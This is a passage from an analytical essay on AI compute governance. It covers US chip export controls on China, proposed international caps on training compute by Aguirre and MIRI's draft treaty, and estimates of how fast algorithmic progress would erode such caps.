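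It is too early to measure the effect. People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot say it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, hardware controls can delay a capable developer considerably, even after it has spent years learning to economize on chips. But this is a forecast relayed by unnamed sources, and a lack of computing power isn't the only thing holding Chinese companies back. Another developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

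China's own factories provide the clearest evidence on Branwen's question. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia sells. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The most powerful is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects this to keep it at least a generation behind until the end of the decade.

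Even this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown. The tightest bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028 would raise that year's figure only to about 11%.

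Branwen was largely right about the engineering. A country with enormous resources and strong reasons to catch up has not managed to reproduce the supply chain. Its best chips trail by three or four years, and its total output is much further behind. Leaks in the controls on machines and memory have also done less damage than leaks in the controls on finished chips, because a smuggled chip works at once, while a smuggled component is useful only to someone who can make the rest.

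### One country held back while others build

The export controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, whereas a restriction meant to prevent AGI would have to hold everyone back. In some ways, that broader restriction would be easier to enforce. Under the present controls, people who smuggle chips or rent out access to them have a growing supply, since Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity sold worldwide is doubling every nine months. A global ban on production would leave them only the existing stock. Chinese developers can also distill the stronger models that Americans build with unrestricted chips, which would be impossible if nobody could build such models.

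Getting countries to adopt a global limit would be far harder. The United States gains an advantage by denying chips to China, much as the five nuclear powers gained from non-proliferation, and it has needed the cooperation of only a few allies. To join a global limit, it would have to give up its own lead in computing. China has responded to the controls by investing heavily in domestic chips, and would have to abandon that investment just as it began to pay off.

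## Limits on training compute and the effect of better algorithms

Unlike a ban on chips, a compute cap allows factories to keep making them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two ways to enforce a cap. Governments can keep the hardware away from people who might break the cap, or they can control how owners configure and run it. The first way is no longer enough for a strict cap. The proposals below use limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a world stock of 50 million could in principle reach the lower limit in about 20 seconds and the higher one in under six hours.

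### Two proposed caps

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an essay first posted in 2023, the physicist Aguirre (2024) calls for indefinite hard limits on the computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast the network runs. He notes that GPT-4, which matched typical people at many intellectual tasks, was trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, and suggests that this amount may mark the threshold of superhuman ability. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing, and a UN agency would eventually share that control. Computation used to train any earlier network that goes into a new one would count toward the new network's training limit, so a developer couldn't split one training run into several legal ones.

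The March 2025 version proposes starting limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running, both adjustable. The training limit is a hundred times the possible danger threshold in the first version. Aguirre wants this limit mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and says a cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerously powerful AGI unless it is quite low. The essay relies more on legal liability and licensing to guard against AGI.

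MIRI's technical governance team proposes a much lower cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so the limit on clusters would make an illegal run on unmonitored chips very slow.

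MIRI also published Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey, which concluded that relinquishment was not viable. Ten years later, MIRI's chief executive told a US Senate forum that computing hardware was a key means of enforcement, and asked for a registry of advanced chips and an alliance to confine them to a few monitored clusters (Bourgon, 2023). This isn't strictly a reversal by the institute, because the survey's conclusion was Sotala and Yampolskiy's own. Scher and colleagues share their worry about cooperation, and concede that the political will for their own proposed treaty does not yet exist.

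*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four specify limits on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so this thousandfold range is unsurprising.

### When a fixed cap would fail

Suppose that training an AGI with today's methods would take R FLOP, that the law allows C, and that better methods halve the requirement every h months. After t months the requirement is R × 2^(−t/h). It falls to the level of the cap when

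t = h × log₂(R/C).

If R is 1,000 times C, the requirement must halve about ten times before the cap fails. That takes about 80 months if h is 8 months, and about 40 if h is 4. These numbers are illustrative, because R is unknown. If R is already below C, the cap never works. If today's methods can't produce an AGI at any scale, R is undefined, and how long the cap lasts depends on a discovery that no trend predicts.

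A mistake about h usually matters more than a mistake about R. If R is ten times larger than expected, the cap lasts 3.3 halvings longer, or about 27 months when h is 8. Doubling h doubles the cap's lifetime. When h is 8, the MIRI team's stricter cap should outlast Aguirre's by about 80 months.

### How fast the requirement falls

The standard estimate of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and newer models perform as if they were larger and had more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report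 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, with efficiency improving two to six times a year.

This estimate assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without particular innovations. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold at small scale, and adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total under a hundredfold.

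Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. It reached a modest level of accuracy with 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, and a better level with 29 times less. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the advantage becomes 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of a reconstructed total gain of 3,360-fold. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything after 2023.

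Developers under a cap would get more than the small-scale gains, because small scale here means around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, and even the 2023 budget is far below the MIRI team's cap. A developer who stays at 10²⁴ FLOP keeps everything the transformer offers at that size but loses the further advantage that would have come from growing. That loss could still matter a lot, because the gains that don't depend on scale come to only 2.6-fold in eleven years. If only those gains continued, the requirement would halve about every eight years, and the illustrative cap would last 80 years instead of 80 months. One more invention as good as the transformer would make that forecast wrong.

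Data on newer models suggest faster algorithmic progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to compare 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and the skill of particular developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5 times between the first and last parts of the period, which implies a halving about every seven months. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

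The most efficient developer matters more for leakage than the average one, because a cap fails once anyone can reach the restricted capability with less compute than the cap allows. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score on the test shrank 50-fold in about two years. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. Some of these models probably learned from the outputs of larger ones, which saves compute only if the larger models already exist.

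The table converts the main estimates into halving times and applies each to a cap one thousandth of the current requirement.

| Estimate | Halving time | Time until the cap fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8.4 months | 7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 4 to 12 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 11 months | 9 years |
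| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | over 20 months | over 16 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 7 months | 6 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from a major developer | under 5 months | under 4 years |

Several of these figures are close together, but that is weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they measure different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

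DeepSeek is the usual example of what a developer can do with restricted hardware. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of its V3 model at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and of its reasoning model R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. These figures cover training but not all the earlier experiments. V3 was at least as good as the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 therefore needed about a seventh of the compute, which amounts to a halving every eight months and is roughly in line with the trend. The American model gpt-oss-120B took a similar amount of compute to DeepSeek's models, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although OpenAI faced no export controls. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft.

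DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that scarcity produces unusual efficiency, but better evidence that a limit on training compute soon becomes less effective. Training V3 took three times the compute that the MIRI team's limit would allow, and algorithms usually improve enough in about a year to close a gap of that size.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Both proposals allow the cap to be lowered as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI team's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. The body would also test models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which should give it some warning of algorithmic progress.

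Lowering the cap works until the cap reaches ordinary computers. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year and the limit on unmonitored clusters falls with it, the limit drops from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. A year later it reaches a high-end gaming card of 2022, and the cap then faces the old problem Berglas raised, that there are computers in every home. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

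They propose restricting the research as well. The draft would prohibit work that advances AI toward superintelligence and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But policing knowledge is much less simple than restricting hardware, and that simplicity was what drew Berglas to hardware. Even an imperfect restriction would help, because the cap's lifetime is proportional to h, so halving the pace of research makes the cap last twice as long.

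Sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency are harder to deal with than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, which is about two years of normal progress at once. They also admit that a different approach to AI might need so little compute that the agreement would fail.

The restriction would also have to reach well beyond algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from 2019 to 2025 with improvements in training text, and found that better data contributed more. The MIRI team's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data, but much of that work looks like ordinary software engineering.

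### Whether a cap slows research by itself

A more hopeful reply is that a cap would slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research, because researchers need compute for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if a method's advantage appears mainly at large scale, researchers limited to small models may overlook the method or even reject it. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

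But their own experiments suggest that this obstacle can sometimes be overcome. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing trends across models of several sizes, all thousands of times smaller than today's. They knew in advance which design had proved better, but someone looking for the next one could use the same method.

Direct measurements disagree about how much a compute cap would slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports two results from a study by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research compute. If the elasticity is well above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, and if it is 0, they can't. Counting all research compute, Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which implies that a cap would do little to slow research. Counting experiments at the scale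 of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0 and implies that a cap would hold research back severely.

A limit on each training run still lets a rich developer do thousands of experiments just below it. The MIRI team's draft is much tighter, because anyone testing an unapproved technique would have to stay under 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the main cap. That would probably slow research, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

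### Compute spent after training

The formula counts only the compute used to train a model. Developers can also improve results by using more compute when they run the model, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but made models much more expensive to run. When h is 8, a tenfold drop in R shortens the time a cap lasts by 27 months, and a limit on training compute alone does nothing to prevent such a drop.

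Aguirre's second limit addresses this, but it is generous. It would let a system run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is roughly the computing power of 100,000 H100s, or of 1,000 human brains by Bostrom's estimate. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training and would let people go on using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these models, so the limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving them. Scher and colleagues accept that if an existing model were already dangerous to run, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive.

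AI systems now do much of that research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Capability also rises when a company adds chips, so this estimate doesn't show that h has halved. If h fell from 8 months to 4, the illustrative cap would last 40 months instead of 80.

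The figure might not stay at 4 either. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating. For that to happen, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute must both increase fast enough. The second is more likely to be the bottleneck. In the central estimate, doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration requires just over 2. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments never holds research back.

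If Tadepalli's accelerating case is right, h keeps shrinking and a fixed cap fails sooner than the formula predicts. In the other case, ideas become harder to find faster than AI can make up for it, and the cap lasts longer. The model holds fixed the compute that runs the AI researchers, but a cap on training would let companies keep adding to that compute.
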